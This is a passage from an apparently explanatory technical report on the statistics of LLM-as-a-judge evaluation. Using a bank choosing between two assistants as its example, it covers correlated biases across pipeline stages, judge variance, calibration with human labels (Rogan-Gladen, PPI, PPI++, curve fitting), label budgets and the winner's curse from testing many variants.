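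The bank picks one rubric, one set of labels and one judge from the many it could have used, and each choice biases the gap between A and B by an amount the bank doesn't know in advance. Suppose each choice is equally likely to favour either assistant, and its effect is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If the three effects are independent, they often partly cancel. Their combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.6 points, and the chance that they favour B by more than 4 points is about 6%.

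If all three stages always favour the same assistant by the same amount, nothing cancels. The standard deviation is then 4.5 points, and the chance of a reversal is about 19%. For a correlation r between the stages, the standard deviation is 1.5 × √(3 + 6r):

| Correlation between stages | Combined standard deviation | Chance that B ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 points | 6% |
| 0.39 | 3.5 points | 12% |
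| 1 | 4.5 points | 19% |

Testing on more conversations doesn't improve these odds, because the same rubric, labels and judge affect every conversation.

The middle row uses the average correlation that Kohli found between the mistakes of nine judges. The correlations for individual pairs ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. These figures come from different judges answering the same questions, so they are only a rough guide to how errors correlate across the stages of one pipeline. They do suggest that the stages' errors are unlikely to be independent if language models help with every stage. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of the questions.

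Errors are especially likely to align when one model does several of the jobs. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models then translated every text into English. The researchers measured self-bias as the number of places a model gained, in a ranking of the three, when it supplied the benchmark instead of the other two models:

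| | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model wrote the texts, and separate software scored the translations | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| The model wrote the texts and scored the translations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.55 |

When the models did both jobs, each ranked itself first, so at least two of the three rankings had the wrong winner. The size of the bias is less certain, because the researchers used the other two models' rankings as a stand-in for true quality, and those models are biased too.

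The bank would run a similar risk if one language model drafted the rubric, checked the references and marked the answers. If that model were biased towards B's layout, it might write a criterion that rewards layout, accept references with the same layout, and mark B leniently. Giving the jobs to different models or people makes this less likely.

Errors can also offset each other. Suppose A is truly 4 points better than B, but the rubric favours B by 5 points and the judge favours A by 4. A then leads by 3 points, and the ranking is correct. If the bank replaces the judge with an unbiased one, B leads by 1 point, so the ranking is wrong even though the judge is better.

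### Random errors shrink the gap

Errors that favour neither assistant can still make a reversal easier. Suppose three successive stages each flip 5% of the pass/fail verdicts at random. As with random label errors, each stage multiplies the gap by 1 − 2 × 0.05, or 0.9. After three stages, 0.9³, or about 73%, of the gap is left, so A's lead falls from 4 points to 2.9.

Random flips alone don't change which assistant is ahead on average, but they lower the bias needed to reverse the order from 4 points to 2.9. Two of the 1.5-point biases would be just enough if both reached the final score in full. Later flips shrink a bias that enters early, so a bias in the last stage, usually the judge, affects the ranking most.

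Detecting the smaller gap would also take the bank about 2.3 times as many conversations as it would need with perfect verdicts.

### Why a 39% error rate may leave the ranking intact

A frightening figure about accumulated errors comes from *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* by Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026). They consider three judges in a row, each of which is right 85% of the time, and calculate the chance that at least one makes a mistake:

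chance of at least one error = 1 − 0.85³ = 0.39

In their example, judges check a hospital discharge summary for factual accuracy, medication safety and clarity. By their calculation, roughly four summaries in ten would contain an undetected evaluation error. They present this as an illustration, and none of the 49 studies they reviewed had measured how errors accumulate. The calculation assumes that the judges' errors are independent, and the 85% comes from published agreement figures, which are not quite the same as accuracy.

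The formula counts any error at any stage, even one that doesn't affect the result, and treats a mistake about clarity the same as one about medication. If the stages flip pass-or-fail verdicts, a second flip undoes the first. With three stages that each flip 15% of verdicts, 39% of answers have at least one flip, but only 33% end up with the wrong verdict.

Even that many wrong verdicts may not change a ranking. The table compares such a pipeline with one whose only fault is that it passes 45 of B's 240 bad answers:

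| | 15% random flips at each of three stages | 45 undeserved passes for B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts across both assistants | 33% | about 2% |
| A's expected score | 60.3% | 80.0% |
| B's expected score | 58.9% | 80.5% |
| Ranked first | A | B |

The pipeline with far more errors gets the order right, because its errors treat both assistants alike.

Correlation between the stages' errors can also reduce the number of faulty answers while making the ranking less trustworthy. Li and colleagues write that correlated errors increase the 39% figure, but their own formula gives about 19% when the correlation is 0.6. The formula is correct about the direction, because correlated judges tend to make their mistakes on the same answers, so fewer answers contain a mistake. If they always erred together, the figure would be 15%. Yet in the bank's example, the chance of a reversal rose from 6% to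 19% when the stages' biases lined up.

The review proposes keeping this error rate below 30% even for low-risk uses, which would require three independent judges to be about 89% accurate each. Such a limit makes sense in a hospital, where a single wrong verdict could affect a patient, but the bank can't use it to tell which assistant is better.

### Total evaluation error

Messing combines the sources of variation in a score into what he calls "total evaluation error". His statistical model treats each mark as an overall average plus several effects. Some answers pass more easily than others. Marks also vary with the wording of the judge's prompt, the choice of judge model and the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is. These effects interact, so a particular judge may give a particular answer unusually low marks. The remaining variation is between repeated runs.

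In simplified form, the uncertainty in a model's average score is:

error variance = item variance / items + prompt variance / prompts + judge variance / judges + leftover variance / total marks

(This version leaves out the interactions and treats the judge as a random choice from a larger group. Messing treats it as a fixed choice and reports its effect separately.)

Adding items reduces the item and leftover terms. It does nothing to the prompt and judge terms, because the bank is still using the same prompt and the same judge. Suppose the standard deviation is 40 points between conversations, 1 point between prompts and 2 points between judges, and that repeated runs always agree:

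| Design | Actual standard error | Standard error from items alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conversations, one judge | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 conversations, one judge | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| 1,000 conversations, three judges | 2.0 points | 1.3 points |

Adding two judges reduces the error more than adding 9,000 conversations does. An ordinary 95% confidence interval uses only the last column. With one judge, that interval would contain the average over all possible judges and prompts about two-thirds of the time for 1,000 conversations, and about a quarter of the time for 10,000.

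Messing found the same problem in real data. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the right value 80% of the time in a test of safety marks and 49% of the time for ratings of political ideology. His wider intervals contained it 93% of the time in both.

The safety marks came from AILuminate, a benchmark of harmful requests. As mentioned earlier, disagreements between three judges accounted for about 44% of the variance in this analysis. The judges marked 141 answers from four models as safe or unsafe, using five prompt wordings and three temperatures, with eight repeats of each combination. The resulting 50,760 marks cost about $12 in total.

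More data can still reduce the error behind the 44% of the variation, because the judges mostly agreed about the overall share of safe answers. They disagreed about which answers were unsafe, and these disagreements can average out over many items. Messing estimates that doubling the number of items would cut the error variance by 38.7%, while using one judge instead of three would roughly double it. The 44% also depends heavily on the judges and the method. In a separate check, the share was 60.6% for three leading commercial models and 28.3% for three open-weight ones. A different statistical treatment of the original data raised it to 87%.

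Total evaluation error measures how consistent a score is, not whether it is correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it perfectly reliable but always wrong. If every judge prefers B's layout, the judges will agree and the estimated error will be small, but B will still have points it doesn't deserve.

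Averaging over several judges can improve accuracy where they make different mistakes, but it can't remove a bias they share. Messing compared language models with nine people who judged whether 50 answers were more favourable to one country or another. A single combination of judge, prompt and temperature matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over judges and temperatures, as the analysis recommended, raised this to 80%. The best combination reached 84%, but a team without human labels wouldn't know which one that was.

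*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a study of classroom teaching, uses a similar method to divide up the error against an outside target instead of the variation in the scores. One part of the error depends on the choice of model and prompt, which the developer controls. Another part is common to all the versions tested, so changing the model or prompt won't remove it. The bank could use its specialists' labels as the outside target, and would then see the faults that consistent judges share.

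Messing's model also omits the interaction between the judge and the model being tested. This interaction matters more for a ranking than anything in the simplified formula, because it includes any extra leniency towards B. In the AILuminate analysis, each item was one model's answer to one request, so any favouritism towards a model is mixed in with the 44%. Having the same judges mark more answers would not average out that favouritism.

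### Measuring how judges treat different models

Anand (2026) measured this missing term in *Ask Which, Not How Good*. The study created 42 systems by giving 14 models three sets of instructions, and used up to nine judges that scored each answer three times from 0 to 5. It then separated the differences between systems that appeared across all judges from those that depended on the judge.

With a single judge, adding items can raise the reliability of the scores only up to a ceiling:

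highest reliability = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

System variance is how much the systems' average scores differ. System-by-judge variance is how much the judges disagree about particular systems. The formula leaves out the number of items because a judge that overrates B will also overrate it on new items.

With six current judges, the ceiling ranged from 0.80 on questions from MT-Bench to 0.93 on questions Anand had selected for separating the systems well. Researchers commonly treat 0.8 as acceptable. Adding an older judge, a deliberately weak one and a duplicate lowered the MT-Bench ceiling to 0.60. A benchmark's reliability figure therefore depends on the judges, and anyone who quotes it should name them.

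These errors are large compared with reported improvements. With one judge from the panel of nine, the smallest difference Anand could reliably detect on MT-Bench was 0.63 points with 30 questions and 0.54 with the full 80. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements in the study were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17. The comparison makes the benchmark look somewhat worse than it is, because it includes the weak judge and uses a generic rubric. When Anand used MT-Bench's own scoring instructions, which include reference answers for some questions, the ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80 on the same material.

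Asking the judge to pick the better of two answers, instead of scoring them, made an even larger difference. The judges then hardly disagreed about the systems, and the ceiling rose to 0.986. This part of the study had only 11 systems, but even the low end of the ceiling's 95% interval was 0.93. The drawback was position bias. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. The bank could compare A and B directly this way if it ran every comparison in both orders.

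The ranking can be wrong even when the ceiling is near 1. If all the judges raise B's score by the same amount because of its layout, the calculation counts that increase as a real difference between A and B.

### Finding the largest source with a pilot

The bank can run a small pilot to find out which stage to fix first. In the pilot, it changes one stage at a time, keeps the assistants' answers the same, and records how much the gap between A and B changes.

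*RubricBench* (2026) used such a swap to trace errors to the rubric. It kept the judge the same and replaced model-written rubrics with human-written ones. The judge's accuracy at picking the better answer rose by 27 points, to about 85%. The remaining errors, about 15%, include mistakes the judge makes even with a good rubric and cases where the better answer is a matter of opinion.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) studied why models do well on tests they wrote themselves. They started with human-made benchmarks and had each of seven models replace one part at a time. On mathematics, a model that supplied the whole test gained about 10% of the typical model's score on average. Rewording the questions alone gave it 2%, writing new questions 2.5%, and supplying the answer labels 9%. Labels mattered most because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, so its wrong labels match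 its wrong answers.

The separate gains add up to almost 14%, more than the 10% from replacing everything, so they overlap. A pilot that changes only one stage at a time can't show this, so it should also include a version with all the stages changed.

One stage can also determine how much another matters. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges marked exam answers with a rubric that included the official answer. The choice of judge accounted for only 0.2% of the variation in scores, compared with about 44% for disagreements between judges on AILuminate. Without the rubric, scores rose and the judges disagreed more. Exam questions have clearer answers than questions about safety, which probably explains some of the difference. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) also found that design choices matter more on subjective tasks. The judge model was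 the largest source of variation in that study, although most of the effects were modest.

A team can't count on a better judge to fix a poor rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, separates errors caused by the judge from errors caused by the prompt's layout, and argues that changing the judge doesn't affect the layout errors. That seems too strong, since some judges strongly prefer certain positions in a list of options and others hardly do. The bank should still test both the judge and the prompt's layout.

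Suppose the bank runs a pilot on 300 conversations. Specialists write a better rubric, correct the references, and mark the answers themselves in place of the judge. The results might be:

| Version of the pipeline | A's lead over B | Change from the original |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −4.0 points | |
| New rubric only | −3.0 points | +1.0 |
| Corrected references only | −2.7 points | +1.3 |
| Specialists instead of the judge | +3.0 points | +7.0 |
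| All three changes | +4.0 points | +8.0 |

The judge is clearly the largest source of error. If a swap changes 10% of the marks, the margin of error on its effect is about 5 points with 300 conversations, so the bank can't tell whether the rubric or the references have any effect. The bank should work on the judge first and then repeat the pilot, because changing the judge may change the rubric's effect.

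A pilot of this size would not detect any of the three 1.5-point biases from the start of this section. Measuring one of them to within 1.5 points would take about 3,400 conversations. Replacing all three stages at once would move the gap by 4.5 points, and 1,000 conversations would be enough to detect that even if 20% of the marks changed. If the bank can afford specialists for only one test, it should compare the whole pipeline with their judgement before looking for the cause of any difference.

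Trying another judge or a paraphrased rubric is much cheaper because it needs no specialists, and the bank can do it on every stored answer. Messing suggests that 180 marks (30 items, two prompts and three repeats), which cost under a dollar, are enough to identify the main source of variation in a score. To check a ranking, the bank needs many more answers and has to look at the gap between the two assistants' scores. In Messing's pilot, a new prompt that lowers both scores by 10 points would look like the largest problem, but it would leave A and B in the same order.

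## Correcting the scores with human labels

Even if the bank chooses its rubric, references and judge carefully, the judge will still make mistakes, and it may make more of them in B's favour. Calibrating the scores against human labels can correct for this. Calibration methods differ in how many labels they need and in how badly they fail when an assumption is wrong.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

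The oldest method comes from medicine. In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to judges by solving the pass-rate equation for the true rate:

corrected rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

To correct A's score, the bank measures the judge's sensitivity and specificity on a sample of A's answers that specialists have labelled. The judge then marks all of A's answers, and the bank puts its pass rate into the formula. The bank does the same for B, with B's own labels:

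- A: (0.760 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 80%
- B: (0.794 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.65 = 76%

Both scores are now right, and A is 4 points ahead instead of 3.4 behind.

This assumes that the bank knows the judge's error rates exactly. In practice it has to estimate them from a limited number of labels, and Lee and colleagues give the resulting uncertainty:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

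Here p is the judge's pass rate on n answers, θ is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the labelled sample. Running the judge on more answers shrinks only the first term. Dividing by J² then multiplies what remains by about 2 when J is 0.7 and by about 11 when J is 0.3.

With 200 labels for A and unlimited judge marks, the margin of error would be 6.4 points. With the same 200 labels alone, the margin would be 5.5 points. So for this judge, the correction removes the bias but gives a less precise answer than the specialists' labels alone. Lee and colleagues derive the condition a judge must meet to improve on the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 85% for the judge to help with any model at all, and above 89% for a model whose true pass rate is 80%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena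 met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, where the judges agreed with people more often, even GPT-4.1-mini met it.

The correction can also make a good ranking worse. In their experiment with six older models, mentioned earlier, Lee and colleagues split the human votes at random into a calibration set and a test set 100 times. The table shows how often each ranking matched the voters' exactly:

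| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Raw scores | Corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

GPT-4.1's raw scores already gave the right order most of the time, and with few labels the correction added more noise than it removed bias. With four times as many labels it helped. (The raw result is lower in the last row because fewer votes were left for the test.)

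### Using one calibration for two models

Since labels are expensive, the bank might label only A's answers and use A's error rates for both assistants. B's corrected score would then be (0.794 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70, or 84.9%, which is further from the truth than the raw score:

| | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 80.0% | 76.0% | +4.0 points |
| Raw score | 76.0% | 79.4% | −3.4 points |
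| Corrected with separate error rates | 80.0% | 76.0% | +4.0 points |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 80.0% | 84.9% | −4.9 points |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 70.8% | 76.0% | −5.2 points |

Dividing by J amplifies the judge's bias toward B. An imperfect judge shrinks the gap between two models, and dividing by J restores the gap if the judge treats both models alike. But this judge is more lenient toward B, which gives B 62 extra passes per 1,000 answers, or 6.2 points. Dividing by J increases those points to 8.9, just as it enlarges any real difference in quality.

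With shared error rates, the specificity cancels out when the bank subtracts one corrected score from the other, which leaves

corrected gap = raw gap / J

As long as J is positive, the corrected gap has the same sign as the raw one, so sharing a calibration can't fix a reversed ranking. It can only make the wrong model's lead look larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that this applies beyond Rogan and Gladen's formula, because any method that recovers the true gap from pass-or-fail marks and one shared calibration has to divide by J.

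### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's pass rate without needing the error rates. It subtracts the judge's average mark from the specialists' average mark on the labelled answers, then adds the difference to the judge's pass rate on the rest.

Suppose specialists label 200 of A's answers and accept 156 (78%), while the judge passes 149 of the same 200 (74.5%). The judge is 3.5 points too strict on this sample. It passes 76% of A's other answers, so the PPI estimate is 76 + 3.5 = 79.5%.

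The same sum can start from the specialists' 78%. The judge passes 1.5 points more of the other answers than of the sample, which suggests that the sample was slightly harder than average, so PPI raises the estimate by 1.5 points. A tuned version called PPI++ raises it by only part of that, depending on how informative the judge is:

estimate = specialists' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample)

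Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. When the judge has marked many more answers than the specialists have, the λ that gives the most precise estimate is about θ(1 − θ)J / [p(1 − p)]. For A this is 0.61, which gives an estimate of 78.9%.

J now multiplies the correction instead of dividing it. If the judge is useless, J is 0, and Rogan and Gladen's formula would divide by zero. Here λ is also 0, so the bank uses only the specialists' labels, as it would without a judge.

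However, PPI needs a random sample. If the bank deliberately labelled equal numbers of good and bad answers from A, the judge would pass 55% of a sample in which only 50% were good. Ordinary PPI would subtract this 5-point excess from A's score, lowering it from 76% to 71%. Rogan and Gladen's formula would still give 80%, because it measures the judge's errors on good and bad answers separately. Lee and colleagues prefer it because a team often collects its calibration set in advance, and the share of good answers in later tests may be different.

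### A comparison in which the truth is known

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares these methods by testing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. The judge saw each model's working, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct option. A third of the questions served as the calibration set. For the shared correction, the study used only Qwen's labels, as if Qwen were the model already in use and Gemma a challenger with no labels.

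With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen were as follows, in percentage points with 95% intervals:

| | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate, twice the labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
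| PPI++, separate, same number of labels as shared | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| PPI++, separate, twice the labels | +14.2 (+9.0 to +19.5) | −0.7 (−5.0 to +3.4) |

In biology, where the raw scores ranked the wrong model first, the shared correction nearly tripled that model's lead. The correction divides the raw gap by J, which was 0.38 for the judge on Qwen's answers, so a gap of −12.7 became about −33. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the shared correction also widened the gap in the wrong model's favour, from −11.5 to −21.8.

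The judge passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and its J on Gemma's answers was just 0.09. The second judge also passed 75% of Gemma's correct answers, so the cause is probably how Gemma explained its working, since a correct answer could fail if it was badly explained. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of the bias, but because J was so close to zero, the resulting interval was more than 100 points wide.

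PPI++ ranked the right model first but estimated its lead at about three times the true figure. The overestimate may be due to chance in which questions were drawn for calibration. The judge's J on Gemma was only 0.09, so PPI++ gives its marks a weight of less than a tenth, and the estimate for Gemma is close to the model's accuracy on 239 labelled questions. That estimate was about 81%, while Gemma's accuracy on the test questions was 77%. The study used only one random split, so it can't show how often PPI++ would be wrong by this much.

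The mathematics result is in some ways more worrying, because nothing looked badly wrong. The models were practically tied and the judge marked both reasonably well, yet the raw scores and the shared correction both put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. Only the methods with separate calibration gave inconclusive results.

### Warning signs

The study recommends two checks before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is whether J is high enough on each model for the correction to be stable. The second is whether J differs between the models, which would mean that they can't share a calibration. In biology, both checks gave a clear warning. J was 0.29 lower on Gemma than on Qwen (interval 0.13 to 0.46). In mathematics, the difference was 0.12 and the interval just included zero, so the second check did not detect the problem. The study treats the checks as warnings and says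 that passing them is not enough to make a comparison trustworthy.

More fundamentally, the difference in J can be zero even when the judge is badly biased. Suppose the judge's sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 and 0.80 on A's answers, and 1.00 and 0.70 on B's. J is 0.70 in both cases, but B gets 10 extra points whatever the quality of its answers, and a shared correction would increase this advantage to about 14 points. In the bank's example, the judge favours B by enough to reverse the ranking, although J differs by only 0.05 (0.70 for A and 0.65 for B).

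The same thing happened with the engineering questions in MMLU-Pro. The interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction inflated Gemma's lead from a true 1.2 points to 20.8. The judge's specificity was 0.64 on Gemma and 0.80 on Qwen, and the interval for that difference clearly excluded zero. In mathematics, too, comparing sensitivities would have revealed the problem, while comparing J did not. The bank should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Since this already requires labels for both assistants, the bank might as well use them to correct each assistant's score separately.

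Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each kind of answer separately if the judge treats some kinds differently. The bank could estimate the judge's error rates for short and long answers, correct each group's score, and average the two scores, weighted by group size. This would remove a bias towards length, though each group needs enough human labels of its own.

### Fitting a curve to finer scores

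Many judges give a score out of 5 or 100 instead of a pass or fail. A team could choose a cut-off and use the methods above, but it would lose the difference between an answer that barely passes and an excellent one. Causal Judge Evaluation (CJE), the method that Landesberg and Narayan developed, keeps the full scores:

1. A trusted but expensive grader, which they call the oracle, rates a small share of one model's answers.
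2. Software fits a curve that predicts the oracle's rating from the judge's score. The curve can rise or stay level but can't fall, so a higher score never predicts a worse answer.
3. The judge scores all the answers from every model, the curve converts each score into a predicted rating, and the software averages these for each model.
4. As in PPI, the software adds the average error of the predictions on the rated answers. It predicts each of these with a curve fitted without that answer, since a curve looks more accurate than it is on the data used to fit it.
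5. To get a confidence interval, the software redraws the data at random up to 2,000 times and refits the curve each time, so that the interval includes the uncertainty about the curve itself.

A calibration curve that never falls can change the gap between two answers' scores but can't reverse their order. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, tested 17 calibration methods on about 62,600 marks from four judges. Most methods brought the marks closer to human ratings, but the median rank correlation with those ratings was 0.494 both before and after. Calibration of this kind won't help a team pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

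It can still change the order of two models, because their averages depend on how far apart the scores are. Suppose specialists accept 10% of the answers that the judge marks 2 out of 5, 80% of those it marks 4, and 90% of those it marks 5:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks on ten answers | ten 4s | seven 5s and three 2s |
| Average mark | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| Predicted acceptance rate | 80% | 66% |

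B has the higher average mark, but going from 2 to 4 raises acceptance by 70 points, while going from 4 to 5 raises it by only 10. Converting the marks to acceptance rates therefore puts A ahead, even though the individual answers stay in the same order. This can't happen with pass-or-fail marks, because two points always lie on a straight line, so one shared set of error rates could never put A back in front.

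The five configurations in Landesberg and Narayan's Chatbot Arena experiment were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a configuration designed to be unhelpful. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, was the oracle.

Averaged over many sample sizes and label budgets, the raw scores ranked 90.9% of pairs of configurations in the same order as GPT-5. The fitted curve raised this only to 91.8%, while combining the judge's score with answer length before fitting the curve raised it to 94.4%. So most of the improvement in ranking came from allowing for length, which can correct for a judge's bias towards long answers. The curve improved the scores' absolute values much more than their ranking, cutting the typical error from 8.3 points out of 100 to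 2.3.

With all the prompts and GPT-5's ratings for 5% of them, the method got 99% of the pairs right and cost about $4, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 rate everything. However, four of the ten pairs included the unhelpful configuration, which ought to be easy to put last. If every method got those four right, the average accuracy on the other six rose from about 85% to 91%.

The larger limitation is that the oracle was GPT-5, not a person. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1-nano come from the same company and may well score answers in similar ways, which would make GPT-5's scores easier to predict from GPT-4.1-nano's than people's scores would be. A bank that used specialists as the oracle should not expect the same accuracy from the same number of labels.

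Landesberg and Narayan also compared their curve with Rogan and Gladen's formula on 9,999 pairs of answers, using a judge whose J averaged 0.41. The typical error was 0.4 points for the curve and 6.1 for the formula. The formula did better when 30% or 70% of the calibration labels were positive, instead of about 51%, as in the test. Its bias then stayed below 1 point, while the curve's estimates were off by 14 points.

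### Checking a calibration on a new model

A fitted curve describes the model whose answers the oracle rated. Landesberg and Narayan recommend checking the curve with 50 to 200 new labels before reusing it for another model. The team compares the trusted ratings of the new model's answers with the curve's predictions and tests whether the average difference is zero. If it isn't, the team should recalibrate or stop reporting a level for that model.

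In their experiment, the curve from Llama 3.3 70B passed the check on the three ordinary configurations and failed on the unhelpful one. GPT-5 rated the unhelpful configuration's answers 31 points lower out of 100 than the curve predicted, but they report that this did not change that configuration's place in the ranking. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini judged its own code, and the check detected a bias of 6.5 points.

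A check of this size is good at catching large failures but can miss the small ones that affect close rankings. For pass-or-fail labels like the bank's, the margin of error would be about 8 points with 50 labels and 4 points with 200. A calibration could pass the check while still favouring B by 4 points, the gap between the two assistants. Landesberg and Narayan say a team that only wants a ranking can put off the check, but they also recommend it when models differ only slightly, which is the better advice. With several hundred labels for each model, the bank could skip the check and calibrate each model separately.

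### How many labels a judge can save

A judge reduces the number of human labels needed only to the extent that its marks predict them. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any unbiased method that uses nothing except the two sets of marks, the labels go further by a factor of at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's marks and the human ones. PPI++ approaches this limit when the judge has marked far more answers than the specialists have. For the bank, ρ² is 0.43 on A's answers and 0.47 on B's, so 100 labels can do the work of about 175 for A and 189 for B. Beyond that, extra judge marks add nothing, however cheap they are.

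They also show that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge's agreement with the human labels is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, so the factor is at most 2. Suppose a new model gives 950 good answers out of 1,000, and the judge agrees with specialists 95% of the time. The judge then makes 50 mistakes, as many as there are bad answers. If all 50 are undeserved fails, the judge fails 100 answers and is wrong about half of them. If all 50 are undeserved passes, the judge passes every answer, so its marks don't help separate good answers from bad ones, despite the 95% agreement.

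When a question has two possible answers and a judge marks against its own answers, its agreement rate equals its accuracy. This gives the earlier limit that a judge no better than the model it marks can at most halve the labelling. The limit may not apply where checking an answer is much easier than writing one. The bank's judge agrees with specialists on 88% of A's answers, which is above A's score of 80%, so the limit doesn't apply to it, but it still cuts the labelling by less than half. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, judges rarely cut the labelling by more than half, and did so only when leading models judged much weaker ones.

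A team can estimate the failure rate slightly more accurately by accepting a small bias. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, and keeps the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This stops a few unusual labels from producing an absurd correction. Compared with PPI++ and similar methods, the method lowered the average squared error by up to 9%, about as much as 10% more labels would. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence, which gives the method extra information, lowered the error by up to 30%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. But Shen and colleagues estimated one model's failure rate at a time, so it is unclear whether the small biases would cancel when a team compares two models.

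### Labels for a four-point gap

The number of labels the bank needs depends mostly on the size of the gap. Suppose it wants an 80% chance that the 95% interval for A's lead will exclude zero. If specialists label separate random samples from the two assistants, and the judge marks far more conversations than they do, the bank needs roughly:

| Method | Labels for each assistant |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | 2,050 |
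| Specialists' labels alone | 1,680 |
| PPI | 1,110 |
| PPI++ | 920 |

With this judge, Rogan and Gladen's formula needs more labels than not using a judge. PPI++ saves nearly half of them, but it still needs 920 for each assistant, which would take a lot of specialists' time. The bank's 1,000 conversations are also too few. Even if specialists marked every answer without a mistake, the bank would have only about a 58% chance of showing that A is better.

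The bank needs fewer conversations if specialists label both assistants' answers to the same ones, because only conversations where the two verdicts differ affect the gap between the assistants. If the verdicts on A and B differ in 20% of conversations, the bank needs about 970 conversations when using specialists' labels alone, instead of 1,680.

Choosing the better assistant takes far fewer labels than proving that it is better. With 200 labels for each assistant, PPI++ would estimate the gap with a margin of error of 6 points, so the bank would seldom get a significant result. But PPI++ would rank A first about 90% of the time, compared with only about 4% for the raw scores from 1,000 conversations. If the gap were 1 point instead of 4, the bank would need 16 times as many labels to get a significant result, or nearly 15,000 for each assistant with PPI++. It might reasonably decide on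 price instead.

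## Picking the best score from many attempts

So far the bank has compared one version of each assistant. A vendor often has many versions, with different prompts or settings, and submits the one with the highest score. Even if all the versions are equally good, some will score higher by chance, and the top scorer is usually one of those. Its score therefore tends to overstate its quality, which statisticians call the winner's curse. This can happen even when the judge is unbiased and nobody has changed a model to suit the judge.

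### How much luck adds

Suppose B's vendor makes 27 variants, and specialists would accept 76% of the answers from each of them. The vendor tests each variant on its own sample of 300 conversations. To leave judge bias out for now, suppose that the marks are perfect. With 300 conversations, a score will typically miss the true rate by about 2.5 points. If these errors follow a normal distribution, then on average

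best score = true rate + E × noise

where E is the expected highest value among K draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest draw is below x only if all K draws are, and the chance of that is Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the chance for a single draw. Taking the average over this distribution gives E:

| Variants tested (K) | Expected highest draw (E) | B's best score, on average |
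|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 77.4% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 78.9% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 79.8% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 81.0% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 82.3% |

With 27 variants, B's best score averages 81%, above A's true score of 80%. If A's vendor tests one version once, with the same noise, B ranks first about 64% of the time. If B's vendor also tested only one version, B would rank first about 13% of the time.

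Repeated testing favours B, the weaker model, only because B's vendor makes more attempts than A's. If A's vendor also tested 27 variants, each with a true score of 80%, both vendors' best scores would be about 5 points too high, and A would rank first more than 98% of the time.

Testing every variant on the same 300 conversations reduces the problem, because an easy batch then raises all the scores together instead of favouring one variant. If the errors in any two variants' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the gain from picking the best falls from 5 points to 5 × √(1 − 0.5), or about 3.5.

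### How much of the gain is real

Real variants are rarely all equally good, so the one with the top score is probably somewhat better than average as well as lucky. The expected share of its lead that is real equals the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality:

real share = true variance / (true variance + error variance)

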